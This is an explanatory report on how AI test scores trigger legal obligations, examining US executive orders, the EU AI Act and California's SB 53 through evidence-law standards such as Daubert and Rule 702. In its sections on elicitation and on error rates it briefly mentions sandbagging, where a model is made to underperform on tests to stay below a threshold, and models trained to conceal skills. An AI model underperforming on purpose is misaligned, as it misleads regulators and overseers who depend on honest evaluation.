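# Scientific-evidence and reasoned-decision standards for AI threshold decisions

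## How an AI test score comes to trigger a legal obligation

Laws, executive orders and AI companies' safety policies increasingly tie duties to a measurement of an AI model, such as the computing power used to train it or its result on a test. Once a model crosses a set threshold, its developer may have to notify a regulator, let officials examine the model early or hold back its release. A threshold decision is a finding that a model has crossed a threshold that triggers such duties. Thresholds appeal to lawmakers because they single out the few most advanced systems, usually called frontier models, and leave other developers alone.

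A legal obligation depends on a conclusion about what a model can do, such as that it could help a moderately skilled criminal break into a hospital's network, but a test result is only a number, such as 75%. Somebody has to justify drawing the conclusion from the number. The agency that chose the test or the company that ran it is best placed to do this, but may be reluctant to. Whether existing law can force them to is a separate question in evidence law, US administrative law and EU law.

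### What a score measures

An evaluation score is the number that results from running a model on a defined set of tasks under stated conditions. A model that finds the planted flaw in 30 of 40 sample programs, with a stated set of tools and one attempt at each, scores 75%. Most such scores come from benchmarks. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) defines a benchmark as a combination of test datasets and performance metrics that a research community takes to represent some task or ability. This definition leaves open whether the benchmark actually represents that task or ability.

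Elicitation covers the prompts, tools, attempts and computing budget that testers use to draw out what a model can do. A model may fail at a code-breaking task when it has to answer in one go, and succeed when testers give it a programming environment and ten tries. The score therefore depends on both the model and the set-up, and a low score may only mean that the testers did not try hard. It may also be deliberate, since a developer whose duties begin at a certain score has a motive to stay below it. Eriksson and colleagues list "sandbagging", in which developers program a model to underperform on a test, among the problems they collect from about 100 critical studies.

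Reliability is the degree to which a test gives the same result when repeated under the same conditions. A language model's output is usually partly random, so a model might solve 60 tasks on Monday and 48 on Tuesday even though nothing has changed. Courts use "reliability" more broadly, to mean that evidence deserves trust, so a test that gives consistent results can still be unreliable in the courts' sense.

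Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what it is said to measure. If a model does well on a set of hacking puzzles because the published solutions were in its training data, the test has measured memory rather than hacking skill, even if its results are perfectly repeatable.

Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, offer a small model that keeps these two kinds of failure apart. They write a score as

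s = q + ξ + ε/B

where q is the model's true quality, which nobody observes, ξ is a systematic bias, ε is random noise and B is the precision of the benchmark. If ε varies independently from run to run with variance σ², the average of n runs has a noise variance of σ²/(nB²), so repetition shrinks the noise as far as the testers can afford. It does nothing to ξ. A benchmark inflated by leaked answers stays inflated by the same amount after a thousand runs, which is why evidence of repeatability cannot stand in for evidence of construct validity. (Esposito and Zhang call B "benchmark validity", which invites confusion. It reflects how well the test items separate the leading models from one another, while failures of construct validity sit in ξ.)

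In the same model, B falls as AI models improve, even if the test stays the same, which affects any legal threshold set on a fixed test. An item contributes most to B when its difficulty is close to the ability of the best current models, and less as answers leak or developers train towards it. Esposito and Zhang point to SuperGLUE, a test of language understanding on which models passed human level within eighteen months of its introduction. A legal threshold set on such a test would soon have caught nearly every new model without distinguishing between them. The equations describe how these factors relate, but they do not give a regulator the size of ξ for any actual test.

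### Writing the argument down

A validity argument is a stated series of reasons and evidence that connects a score to the conclusion drawn from it and the use made of it. For a cyber test, the argument might depend on five claims, any of which could be false even if the others were true: the model solved the tasks; it had not seen the answers; the tasks require the same skills as real intrusions; real networks do not differ from the test network in ways that would defeat the model; and a model with those skills is dangerous enough that officials should examine it before release.

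*Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026) proposes that regulators require institutions to set out such an argument in a document called a Validity Case. The paper covers AI claims about people. In its main example, an employer uses a model to predict how long staff will stay. Managers read a low forecast as a sign of poor diligence, and the firm rejects the applicant. An accurate forecast is not evidence that the model measures diligence or that rejecting low scorers improves recruitment.

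An institution making a Validity Case would have to support three things besides predictive accuracy. Construct validity is one. Internal validity, which Mukundan and colleagues use in a wider sense than usual, concerns whether the study supports the asserted relationship within the setting studied, given possible confounding, selection and leakage of test data. External validity concerns whether that support carries over to the people, times and working conditions in which the institution will use the system. The institution would also name who answers a challenge and which changes, such as a new version of the model, call for fresh validation. An assessor would then reach one of four findings:

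- The claim has no defensible meaning, and the institution must reformulate or withdraw it.
- The claim makes sense but the evidence falls short, so the institution must gather more, narrow the use or refrain from relying on the claim.
- The evidence supports a bounded use, and the institution may make that use only.
- The evidence contradicts the claim, and the institution must suspend its reliance and look again at past decisions.

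Mukundan and colleagues want the evidence standard fixed before testing where feasible, which would stop an institution from choosing the standard after seeing the score. They do not set a universal accuracy figure.

Different theories about a model's hidden traits can explain the same capability test results equally well. Let p(o) be the distribution of what testers observe and q(z | o) a theory of the hidden trait z behind the observations. Every choice of q yields a joint distribution p(o)q(z | o) that fits the observations equally well, so more observations of the same kind cannot show which theory is right. If "the model can hack" and "the model remembers the solutions" both predict the same high score, running the test again won't help testers distinguish them. They need a different kind of evidence, such as results on tasks written after the model's training ended.

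The reasoning about evidence transfers to frontier models, since none of it depends on the subject of the test being a person. Mukundan and colleagues, however, derive the institution's legal burden from dignity, autonomy and privacy, as India's Supreme Court recognised them in its 2017 *Puttaswamy* judgment, so a company that objects to the classification of its product would need a different legal ground. The Validity Case is also only a proposal, and Mukundan and colleagues accept that its effectiveness still needs empirical study.

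### The triggers now in use

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which the Federal Register published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Section 3 set a 60-day deadline for the Treasury, the Department of War (through the National Security Agency, or NSA) and the Department of Homeland Security (through its cybersecurity agency, CISA) to complete two tasks in consultation with other officials. The three departments had to develop a classified process for benchmarking the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models, with a threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model", and design a voluntary framework for the developers of such models.

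Section 3(a) gives the NSA's Director a decision, but leaves some doubt about whether it is where to set the threshold or which models meet it. The section first mentions the threshold at which a model should be designated, then adds, "Such a determination shall be made by the Director of NSA". Read literally, this means the Director sets the threshold. Rosen and O'Brien, in *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order on AI Innovation*, take it to mean that the Director determines which models are covered. Mingyan Liu, in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), takes it to give the Director both powers, and objects that an agency that both sets and applies the standard has no outside expert to catch its mistakes. Liu would leave the final decision with the government but use federally funded research centres as independent assessors,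 which already hold clearances and take no money from AI developers.

Under the framework, a developer can ask the government whether a model in development meets the designation. It can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", and work with officials to choose those partners. The 30 days run before this first outside release, which may come well before the public release. Section 3(c) bars reading section 3 as authorising a mandatory licence or preclearance, and section 5(c) disclaims any right enforceable in court against the government.

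On paper, a designation invites a developer to give access but does not require it. One critic, Abundance Institute head Christopher Koopman, pointed out that a developer can refuse access but not the label, which the NSA applies "through a classified benchmark you can’t see or contest" (quoted in Breaking Defense, 2026). The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an advocacy piece, focuses instead on the government's conduct. It recounts that the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models on 12 June, which removed them from public access. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. These events are good evidence that a developer takes a risk by refusing, but weaker evidence about the benchmark, because the export controls came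 from a different department less than two weeks after the order, well before the deadline for the classified threshold.

Little is public about how officials apply the order. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) noted in July that the order itself does not define "covered frontier model", and warned of gaps in coverage if major developers stay out or the criteria prove too narrow. A White House official confirmed on 3 August that the framework was final but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft, Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done*. The order classifies the benchmark and the threshold but not the framework. The White House still decided to show the framework only to participating companies,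 according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026) listed the models it covers among the unknowns in *The Many Open Questions*.

The leaked test for a covered model reads more like a description than a score. Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) cites people briefed at the White House, who said that a covered model is closed-source, has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses national security risks, and that the framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art". A month later, sources for Axios' *Scoop: Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026) still counted the definition among the open questions. One described it as the government telling companies that they know when they are making a new frontier model. It is unclear how this verbal test relates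 to the NSA's classified threshold. Either the threshold alone determines whether a model is covered, or officials weigh it with other considerations, and anyone contesting a designation would need to know which.

The European Union's AI Act uses both training compute and capabilities to identify general-purpose models "with systemic risk". *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* explains that a model belongs in this category if it has "high impact capabilities", which the Act presumes once training has taken more than 10^25 floating-point operations. The European Commission can also designate a model, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel, using criteria that include benchmark results and the number of users.

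California's SB 53, enacted in 2025, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and places its heavier duties only on those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These large developers must publish a framework with thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. Each developer sets its own thresholds and judges whether its model has crossed them.

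### Counting operations and testing abilities

Of the triggers above, compute triggers depend on how many arithmetic operations were used to train the model, and capability triggers depend on what a test shows the finished model can do.

Training compute is easy to prove because a developer can estimate it before training begins and check it afterwards, and two honest engineers with the same records should get similar figures. But compute is a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk, and *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* warns that rules built on nested proxies tend to drift away from their purpose. Better algorithms let developers build highly capable models with less compute, so a fixed compute threshold misses more and more of the models its drafters meant to cover.

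A capability trigger is more directly tied to the danger than a compute trigger, so it requires more proof. Whoever writes a compute rule makes the doubtful inference from operations to risk once, for all models, and the official who applies the rule only has to count. An official who applies a capability rule must also be ready to defend the measurement, including whether the testers used enough tools and attempts, whether a second run would give the same answer, and whether the tasks represent the ability in question. A finding that a model has dangerous cyber capabilities is also a prediction about how it would behave in networks where nobody has tried it, while a finding that it took 2 × 10^26 operations to train only describes something that has already happened.

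President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023, which President Trump has since rescinded, had a broad definition based on dangerous capabilities, but its reporting duties applied above an interim threshold of 10^26 training operations (10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data). SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, at one stage also covered any model trained with enough compute that one "could reasonably be expected" to match a 10^26-operation model of 2024 on common benchmarks. After industry objections, the legislature replaced this capability test with a training-cost floor of $100 million, which accountants can check. The change removed a difficult question of proof but also reduced the bill's coverage, because the capability test had brought in additional models and the cost floor excluded some.

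Tech Policy Press' *Five questions the US government should answer* suggests that officials could keep their cyber tests classified but publish a computing or capability screen, so that developers would at least know whether they were under review. Officials would still need to justify the classified tests separately.

### Where a score meets the law

A score can reach a court in three legal settings, and the person who has to defend it changes from one to another.

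A general rule sets one threshold for every model. A challenger has few ways to attack a threshold set by statute, but can make an agency defend one set by regulation. The dispute is then about why the agency chose that test and that number for the whole class of models.

A decision about one model applies a threshold, or a looser standard, to a named product. The European Commission's designation power works this way, and so does the NSA's power, as Rosen and O'Brien read it. Even if the threshold is sensible, the finding may be wrong because the testers mishandled the model or stopped after a single attempt.

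In a lawsuit, the score is evidence, and it may matter a great deal even if it never triggered a legal duty. There may be no official threshold, and no agency need be involved. For example, a hospital that sues a developer after an attack might offer the developer's own test results to prove that the company knew what its model could do. The party offering the score, usually through an expert witness, has to persuade the judge that it is admissible.

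### A hypothetical case: Model A

In an invented example unrelated to the NSA's classified benchmark, a US agency designates any AI model that solves at least 50 of 100 cyber tasks. Model A solves 53 in one run with one set of tools. Nobody has compared the tasks with real attacks.

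## What the Daubert criteria ask of a test score

If a party relied on Model A's score in a federal trial, it would usually need an expert witness to explain the score, and Federal Rule of Evidence 702 would govern what that witness could say. The rule binds courts rather than agencies, so the officials who designated Model A would not have had to satisfy it. But judges have used the rule for three decades to decide when a measurement deserves trust, and most of the questions they ask about evidence such as a blood test also apply to a benchmark.

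### The rule and the cases behind it

For much of the twentieth century, American courts followed *Frye v. United States*, a 1923 decision about the polygraph, and admitted scientific evidence only if scientists in the field generally accepted the method. The National Academies' *The Admissibility of Expert Testimony* (2025), a chapter of the *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence* written for federal judges, describes how the Supreme Court replaced this standard.

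*Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993) began with families who blamed birth defects on Bendectin, an anti-nausea drug that the mothers had taken in pregnancy. The trial judge shut out their expert evidence, which drew on animal studies, chemical analysis and recalculated epidemiological data, because scientists did not generally accept these as ways of proving causation. The Supreme Court rejected general acceptance as the only test. It told trial judges to decide for themselves whether a method is reliable, in the courts' broad sense of trustworthy, and gave them five factors to consider:

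- whether anyone can test the technique, or has tested it;
- whether it has gone through peer review and publication;
- its known or potential rate of error;
- whether standards exist that control how people carry it out;
- how widely the relevant scientists accept it.

A method can pass without satisfying every item on this list. The evidence must also "fit" the case, meaning that it bears on the question the case raises. In the Court's example, knowledge of the phases of the moon can help to prove that a certain night was dark, but without some further link it cannot help to prove that a person behaved irrationally that night.

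In *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997), experts cited real studies to blame a man's lung cancer on industrial chemicals called PCBs, but their conclusion went beyond those studies. In one study, infant mice had developed a different cancer. Of four studies of people, two found no significant link, one did not mention PCBs, and one covered people who were also exposed to other carcinogens. The Court held that a judge may exclude an opinion when there is "too great an analytical gap" between it and the data. Justice Stevens objected that the majority had rejected the studies one at a time, although the experts had relied on the combined weight of them all.

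In *Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999) the Court extended the judge's duty to all expert evidence, including evidence based on experience. A tyre analyst had devised a test for defects based on four signs of underinflation. He found some of those signs and still blamed a defect. The Court upheld the exclusion of his testimony. It asked whether an expert shows the same intellectual rigour in court as a practitioner does in the field, and doubted that the analyst would have reported such a finding to an employer.

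Some judges kept treating weak foundations for expert testimony as a matter for the jury, so a December 2023 amendment to Rule 702 wrote the burden of proof into the rule. The party offering the expert must show that, more likely than not, the testimony will help the jury, rests on sufficient facts or data, comes from reliable principles and methods, and reflects a reliable application of them to the case. The amendment also targets experts who overstate what their method supports. The party must show that the expert reached the conclusion reliably but need not prove that it is right, so two experts who disagree can both be admissible.

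Appeals courts overturn a trial judge's ruling on expert evidence only for abuse of discretion. Two judges could therefore make opposite rulings on the same benchmark, and both rulings could stand on appeal.

### Applying the criteria to a benchmark

Alexander (2026), a contributor to a blog on drug and device litigation, points out that an AI system has so many parts that a court must first ask what is being tested. The same question applies to an evaluation score, which depends on the tasks, the model version, the tools given to the model and the program that marks the answers. An expert who can vouch for the tasks may not know how the answers are marked.

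Testing a benchmark, in Daubert's sense, means drawing a prediction from it that could turn out wrong, then checking that prediction. An agency might predict that models scoring above 50 get further into a defended practice network than models scoring below 50. It could run a dozen models on both the benchmark and the network and compare the results. Nobody has done this for Model A's test, so the testing factor counts against the score no matter how many models have been run on it.

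Peer review poses a problem peculiar to AI, because publishing a benchmark lets outsiders find flaws in the tasks but may also put the answers into the next model's training data. If the benchmark is classified, most qualified reviewers cannot see it. *Daubert* did not require publication, so a developer or agency could publish the method with a few retired tasks and let independent reviewers inspect the rest under a duty of secrecy. Merely stating that experts checked the benchmark would be weaker, because the opponent could not find out what they had checked.

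On remand in *Daubert*, the Ninth Circuit added that research carries more weight if the experts did it independently of the lawsuit. That favours tests a developer ran in the ordinary course of business over tests one side's lawyers commissioned. The distinction is an imperfect guide here, because a developer has a motive to stay below a threshold long before anyone sues.

Standards for how a test is run matter more for a language model than for most laboratory equipment, because small changes in procedure can change the score substantially. A protocol would have to specify the model version, the instructions, the tools, the number of attempts, the time and computing budget, and the rule for marking partial success. Two careful laboratories could differ on whether a solution on the fourth attempt counts as a success. If the threshold was set for one attempt, a score from ten attempts is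 a result on a different test.

Contamination is harder to control because the test tasks may have entered the training data months before the test, when the developer collected it. A useful protocol would include a search of the training data for the tasks, a set of new tasks written after training ended, or both. The developer holds the training data, so an agency without access to it would have to rely on new tasks.

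General acceptance is easy to claim for a famous benchmark, but the claim can be misread. If every large developer reports results on a test, that is evidence that they accept it for comparing models, but little evidence that security specialists accept it as a measure of danger. An opposing lawyer could quote many criticisms from the studies that Eriksson and colleagues collected.

### Why fit comes closest to construct validity

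A test has construct validity if it measures the property it is meant to measure, and evidence has fit if it bears on an issue in the case. When the issue is whether a model has that property, the two requirements are nearly the same. For example, if a model's score on a hacking test reflects remembered solutions, the score does not help a jury decide whether the model can hack.

A benchmark might be an excellent measure of the ability to find flaws in source code but a poor fit in a case about whether the model helped an unskilled criminal write convincing emails to hospital staff. A judge therefore has to know precisely what the party wants to prove before deciding whether the score fits. For AI evidence generally, Baker and Hobart (2025), in *Reference Guide on Artificial Intelligence*, another chapter of the judges' manual, similarly suggest that judges start by asking how a party is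 using a model and whether its designers made it for that purpose. Researchers build many benchmarks to rank models against one another, which is a different purpose from imposing duties on a model.

Opposing counsel could also attack the same weakness as an analytical gap under *Joiner*. Model A found planted flaws in isolated tasks, so an expert who concludes that it could break into a working hospital network has to explain why those flaws resemble real ones and why the hospital's defenders would not stop the model. Justice Stevens's approach would help only an expert who had several kinds of evidence to combine, such as results from practice networks, a trial in which novices used the model, and records of actual misuse, rather than the score of 53 alone.

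The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *May 7, 2026 Meeting* (2026), the briefing book of the committee that drafts the federal evidence rules, describes a patent case, *Jackson v. Nuvasive*, in which a damages expert relied on two commercial scoring tools. He could not explain how one of them calculated a patent's importance. He understood the other, which was labeled "AI-powered", but he had weighted its input factors equally without any reason connecting them to a patent's value. The court called one factor, the number of inventors, a "dubious" indicator and excluded his testimony. Understanding how the second score was calculated was not enough, because the expert had no evidence that it measured value. A composite cyber index that averages ten subtests with equal weights would be open to the same objection.

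*Kumho* extends these demands to judgements based on experience. A veteran penetration tester who spends a week with a model and calls it dangerous may testify, but has to explain how that experience leads to the conclusion. The decision also suggests that an expert who relies on a single run in court is less rigorous than the field if the laboratory's own engineers repeat the test five times before trusting it for internal use.

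### What error rate means when nobody knows the true value

Estimating a test's error rate requires knowing the right answers. Laboratories can do this for DNA software by running it on mixed samples from known people, and for a breath tester by feeding it vapour from a solution of known alcohol content. They can't do the same for a test of AI hacking ability, because there is no reference model whose real-world hacking ability is established in advance.

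Some exercises can partly substitute for a known error rate. Engineers can mark a sample of answers by hand and count how often the marking program was wrong. They can train a model to conceal a skill and see how often a test team recovers it. They can also compare scores with results on a practice network, if they accept the network as a stand-in for a real one. Each exercise gives an error rate for one step of the validity argument, but not the rate at which designations are wrong.

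The official note to the 2023 amendment, which Garrett (2024), in *AI Due Process and Scientific Evidence*, discusses, says that a judge assessing forensic testimony should where possible receive an estimate of the method's error rate. For Model A, an expert could offer only a sampling calculation. Treat the 100 tasks as independent draws from a large pool of similar tasks, and let p be the proportion of the pool that the model would solve. With 53 successes the standard error is

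√(0.53 × 0.47 / 100) ≈ 0.05

and a 95% interval for p runs from about 43% to 63%. The threshold of 50 lies well inside it, so the data are compatible with a model clearly below the line and with one clearly above it.

Under the same assumptions, a model that would solve 45% of the pool has about an 18% chance of being misclassified by scoring 50 or more, and a model that would solve 55% has about a 13% chance of being misclassified by scoring below 50. The chances differ because a score of exactly 50 counts as crossing the threshold.

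The 18% is the chance that a 45% model crosses the line. The chance that a model which crossed the line is a 45% model also depends on how many such models officials test. If nine developers each submit a 45% model and one submits a 55% model, officials can expect about 1.6 wrong designations and 0.9 right ones, so nearly two designations in three would be wrong. An expert who told a jury that the 18% was the chance that Model A's designation was mistaken would be making an error familiar from DNA cases.

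The calculation also leaves out several things that could matter more than the sampling error.

Tasks are rarely independent. Suppose the 100 tasks come in 20 families of five, with each family built around one type of flaw, and results within a family have a correlation of 0.5. The usual correction divides the sample size by 1 + (5 − 1) × 0.5 = 3. The test carries about as much information as 33 independent tasks, and the interval widens to roughly 36% to 70%.

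The phrase "true rate" is also ambiguous, because a rule may refer only to these 100 tasks. Suppose Model A always solves 50 of them, never solves 44, and solves each of the remaining six half the time. Its score will then always fall between 50 and 56, so it would meet the threshold on every run. The interval from 43% to 63% would overstate the uncertainty about whether the model meets the rule, though its performance on other tasks would remain uncertain. An expert therefore has to say whether the error rate applies to these 100 tasks or to a larger pool.

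Leaked answers shift the whole interval upward. If ten of the tasks were in the training data and Model A solved all ten from memory, it solved 43 of the other 90, or 48%. In Esposito and Zhang's model, this inflation is part of ξ.

Elicitation can change the score more than any of this. If each attempt had an independent 53% chance of success on every task, allowing a second attempt would raise the expected score to 78%. The real gain would be smaller, because the model is almost certain to fail some tasks and to pass others, but even a small gain would exceed the three-point margin by which Model A crossed the threshold. The calculation also includes no comparison to real attacks, so it cannot establish whether a model that scores 53% is dangerous.

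Variation between runs may trouble a court even without the statistics. In *Matter of Weber* (2024), a New York judge considered testimony from an expert who had checked his damages figures with Microsoft's Copilot and could not recall his prompt. The court repeatedly entered a prompt of its own into Copilot and got a different figure each time. The New York City Bar Association later asked whether judges would see such variation as inherently unreliable or accept some of it. For a benchmark, accepting some variation is more sensible, provided that the expert reports the spread.

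### DNA software and breath tests

Courts have more experience with software that scores people. In *United States v. Gissantaner* (2021), the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit considered STRmix, a program that interprets mixed DNA. Michigan police had found a pistol with DNA from three people on it. Daniel Gissantaner, whose felony record barred him from having a gun, matched a person who had contributed about 7% of the DNA. STRmix calculated that the mixture was 49 million times more likely if he had contributed to it than if he had not. The trial judge heard from two court-appointed experts and excluded the result.

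The appeals court applied the Daubert factors and reversed. Scientists could test STRmix on DNA mixtures of known origin, and they had done so. More than 50 peer-reviewed articles discussed the program. Its developers had written many of them, but the court accepted this because other scientists had been able to look for flaws. In one study, STRmix correctly excluded about 99% of some 300,000 people whose DNA was known not to be in a mixture. Forensic bodies had issued guidelines for using STRmix, and many laboratories, including the FBI's, had adopted it.

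Almost all the support for STRmix depended on DNA mixtures whose contributors the researchers already knew. An AI benchmark without such reference cases could have as many articles and users and still lack the central evidence. The case also gives weaker support for extrapolation than the long list of studies suggests. In 2016 the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology found software of this kind reliable for three-person mixtures in which the smallest contributor supplied at least a fifth of the DNA. Gissantaner's supposed share was far below that. Later validation work satisfied the court, which left the remaining disagreement over small samples to cross-examination. A judge ruling today would have to apply the 2023 wording of Rule 702, and the National Academies advise caution with cases decided before it.

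The choice of experts can settle such disputes. Schwartz (2024), in *When Disciplines Disagree*, finds that when forensic scientists and computer scientists disagree about forensic programs, courts overwhelmingly side with the forensic scientists, even on questions of software. Abebe, Hardt and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Scrutiny of Evidentiary Statistical Software*, add that defence lawyers often cannot fully examine the programs used against their clients. AI evaluation has no equivalent of the established crime laboratory, so it is hard to predict whom a judge would treat as the relevant community. If the judge chooses the people who build and sell benchmarks, general acceptance will be easy to show.

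New Jersey's breath-test litigation is a closer parallel to a threshold decision, because the law there makes it an offence to drive with a blood alcohol level of 0.08% or more, so guilt depends on the number itself. In *State v. Chun* (2008), the state's Supreme Court considered the Alcotest 7110, a machine that takes at least two breath samples and requires the readings to agree within a set tolerance. At the time, New Jersey applied *Frye* in criminal cases (it moved to a Daubert-type standard in 2023). The court had software specialists review the machine's source code, and they found, among other things, a programming error that could produce a wrong result when the machine needed a third sample. The court held the Alcotest scientifically reliable on the condition that the state correct the error and prosecutors produce documents showing that the particular machine was in working order.

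The same court enforced those procedures strictly in *State v. Cassidy* (2018). A police sergeant who calibrated the machines was accused of skipping a required check of the test solution's temperature with a thermometer traceable to the National Institute of Standards and Technology. He had handled machines used for more than 20,000 breath tests. The state argued that other safeguards would have caught a bad calibration, but the court held that the state had not proved this by clear and convincing evidence. It ruled results from the affected machines inadmissible without requiring drivers to show that their own readings were wrong.

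A court that followed *Cassidy* might exclude Model A's score because of an undocumented change of tools or an unrecorded number of attempts, until the party offering the score showed that the lapse did no harm. The developer would not have to prove that the true score was 48. *Cassidy* helps challengers, but New Jersey required clear and convincing evidence in a setting where a reading could convict someone, while Rule 702 requires only a showing of more likely than not. New Jersey could also exclude readings over a missing thermometer because everyone agreed on the correct procedure, whereas for frontier models the protocol itself is often disputed.

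### The stalled rule on machine-generated evidence

Rule 702 applies when an expert testifies, but it does not clearly apply when a party offers software output directly or through a witness who ran the software and knows nothing more about it. Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law’s AI Problem* (2026) reproduces law professor Jeffrey Bellin's example of this gap, in which no rule squarely stops a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the culprit.

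The drafting committee proposed Federal Rule 707 to close the gap. The version published for comment in August 2025 required "machine-generated evidence" offered without an expert to meet the requirements of Rule 702 if the same statement from a human witness would have been expert testimony. It exempted simple scientific instruments.

The committee reporter counted three of 59 comments as supporting the text outright, 27 as supporting it with changes and 27 as opposing it. Many commenters thought the term "machine-generated" was far too broad. Some feared that a rule meant to restrict AI evidence would be read as permission to offer such evidence without an expert. The Justice Department called the proposal premature. It also warned that hearings would centre on the tool rather than on one expert's opinion, so a single ruling could affect later cases and parties would litigate strategically.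 That concern would be acute for a benchmark, because a ruling against the one used on Model A would give every other designated developer a ready-made argument.

On 7 May 2026 the committee considered a redraft that covered only products of artificial intelligence, required notice to the other side, and ordinarily required an expert, though a judge could accept other proof in exceptional circumstances (Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, 2026). The draft note directed judges to ask whether developers had validated the system in conditions similar to the case, whether independent bodies had evaluated it, and whether anyone could reproduce or audit the output. A system that nobody could explain might still pass if validation studies showed a low error rate.

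The committee did not recommend the redraft for a new round of comment. It planned to hear from technology experts in the autumn, and it reported this to its parent body, the Standing Committee, as an information item for the June meeting. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) put the earliest possible effective date more than three years away. There was no sign of revival in the autumn. Bellin's abstract, posted in October, says the proposal did not survive public comment, and Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* says officials are "inching toward mothballing" the project.

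Even if adopted, Rule 707 would reach only some evaluation scores, because a score that describes an AI model is not necessarily produced by one. If a simple script checks whether Model A retrieved the right password from each practice system, the count of 53 comes from ordinary software. If a second language model reads the transcripts and judges which attempts succeeded, the count depends on AI judgement, and the redraft would probably cover it. Either way, Rule 702 already applies when a party calls an expert to explain the score, and a sensible opponent will object if the party offers the score without an expert.

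### Wexler's case against fixed thresholds

The Daubert criteria list what a judge should consider but set no passing score. In *Metrics Not Thresholds*, Wexler (2026) argues that regulators of AI tools in criminal justice should likewise require or encourage measures of reliability that the eventual decision-makers can understand, rather than set a minimum level of performance that a tool must reach before use.

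A regulator following Wexler would publish how often a cyber benchmark for frontier models agreed with expert judgement, along with the spread between runs and the evidence on leaked answers, and leave officials and courts to weigh them for the purpose at hand. It would not declare the benchmark fit for use because the agreement rate was 90%. This is better than setting a single pass mark, because a benchmark accurate enough to choose which models deserve a closer look may be far too inaccurate to justify blocking a release, and a single pass mark would either forbid the first use or permit the second.

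The argument applies less easily to the threshold that determines which models are covered. A juror can give a DNA result partial weight alongside other evidence, but an official applying a threshold has to decide whether the developer's duties begin. Reporting Model A's result as "53, with an interval from 43 to 63" is more honest than reporting "covered", but the official still has to make that decision.

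Better metrics expose that choice but do not remove it. Suppose the agency designated a model only when the whole 95% interval lay above 50%. A developer would escape designation with any score below 60. The chance of wrongly designating a 45% model would fall from 18% to about 0.2%, but the chance of missing a 55% model would rise from 13% to about 82%. Which rule is better depends on whether a needless month of government access is worse than the release of an unexamined model, and no measure of reliability can settle that.

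Breath testing is the strongest case against rejecting all fixed limits. With a fixed limit of 0.08%, drivers know what the standard is and officers can't adjust it for each driver. The limit works tolerably well because laboratories can check the machine against a known quantity and courts have enforced the testing procedure. An AI threshold offers the same advantages in principle. Where there is no known quantity to check against, Wexler's advice is most persuasive about what should follow when a score narrowly crosses the threshold. A score of 53 could trigger a repeat test on new tasks, with the heavier duties deferred until the result is known.

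## Developers' own threshold findings in enforcement and liability suits

Most threshold findings about frontier models come from the companies that build them. OpenAI, for example, assesses new models under its Preparedness Framework, a published policy that defines "High" and "Critical" levels of dangerous capability and lists safeguards for each. A company that ignored such a policy used to risk little beyond bad publicity, but since California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, it may also face a penalty.

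### What SB 53 and the RAISE Act require

In September 2024, the month he vetoed SB 1047, Governor Newsom asked a group of academics for advice on governing AI. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, recommended a "trust but verify" approach, in which companies publish more about their models and outsiders can check what they publish. They also noted that AI evaluation is not yet a rigorous science. SB 53 requires companies to publish a good deal of information, but very little of it has to be checked.

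In the law's definitions, which CounselStack reproduces, the count of 10^26 operations includes later fine-tuning, and the $500 million revenue threshold for the heavier duties includes affiliates' revenue. The law concerns "catastrophic risk", which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control.

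SB 53's wording on cyberattacks may leave out much ordinary misuse, because a criminal who directs a model step by step against a hospital's network arguably supplies the human oversight. A developer whose published policy sets a threshold for such misuse could therefore argue that the threshold falls outside the law.

California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires a large developer to comply with the framework it publishes. The framework must cover the company's thresholds, what it does when a model crosses one, how it uses outside assessors, and how it manages the risks of using models internally. When the company deploys a new model, it must also publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results. The section does not specify a test or set a minimum standard of validity. The company may redact trade secrets and security details but must keep the full text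 for five years, so an investigator could later ask for it.

The same section bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and compliance with the framework. It exempts a statement that was "made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances". Both conditions must hold, so a sincere belief in a careless test would not be enough. The exemption covers only statements, so a developer cannot use it to excuse breaking its own framework.

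California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* allows only the Attorney General to sue for these violations and limits the penalty to $1 million for each.

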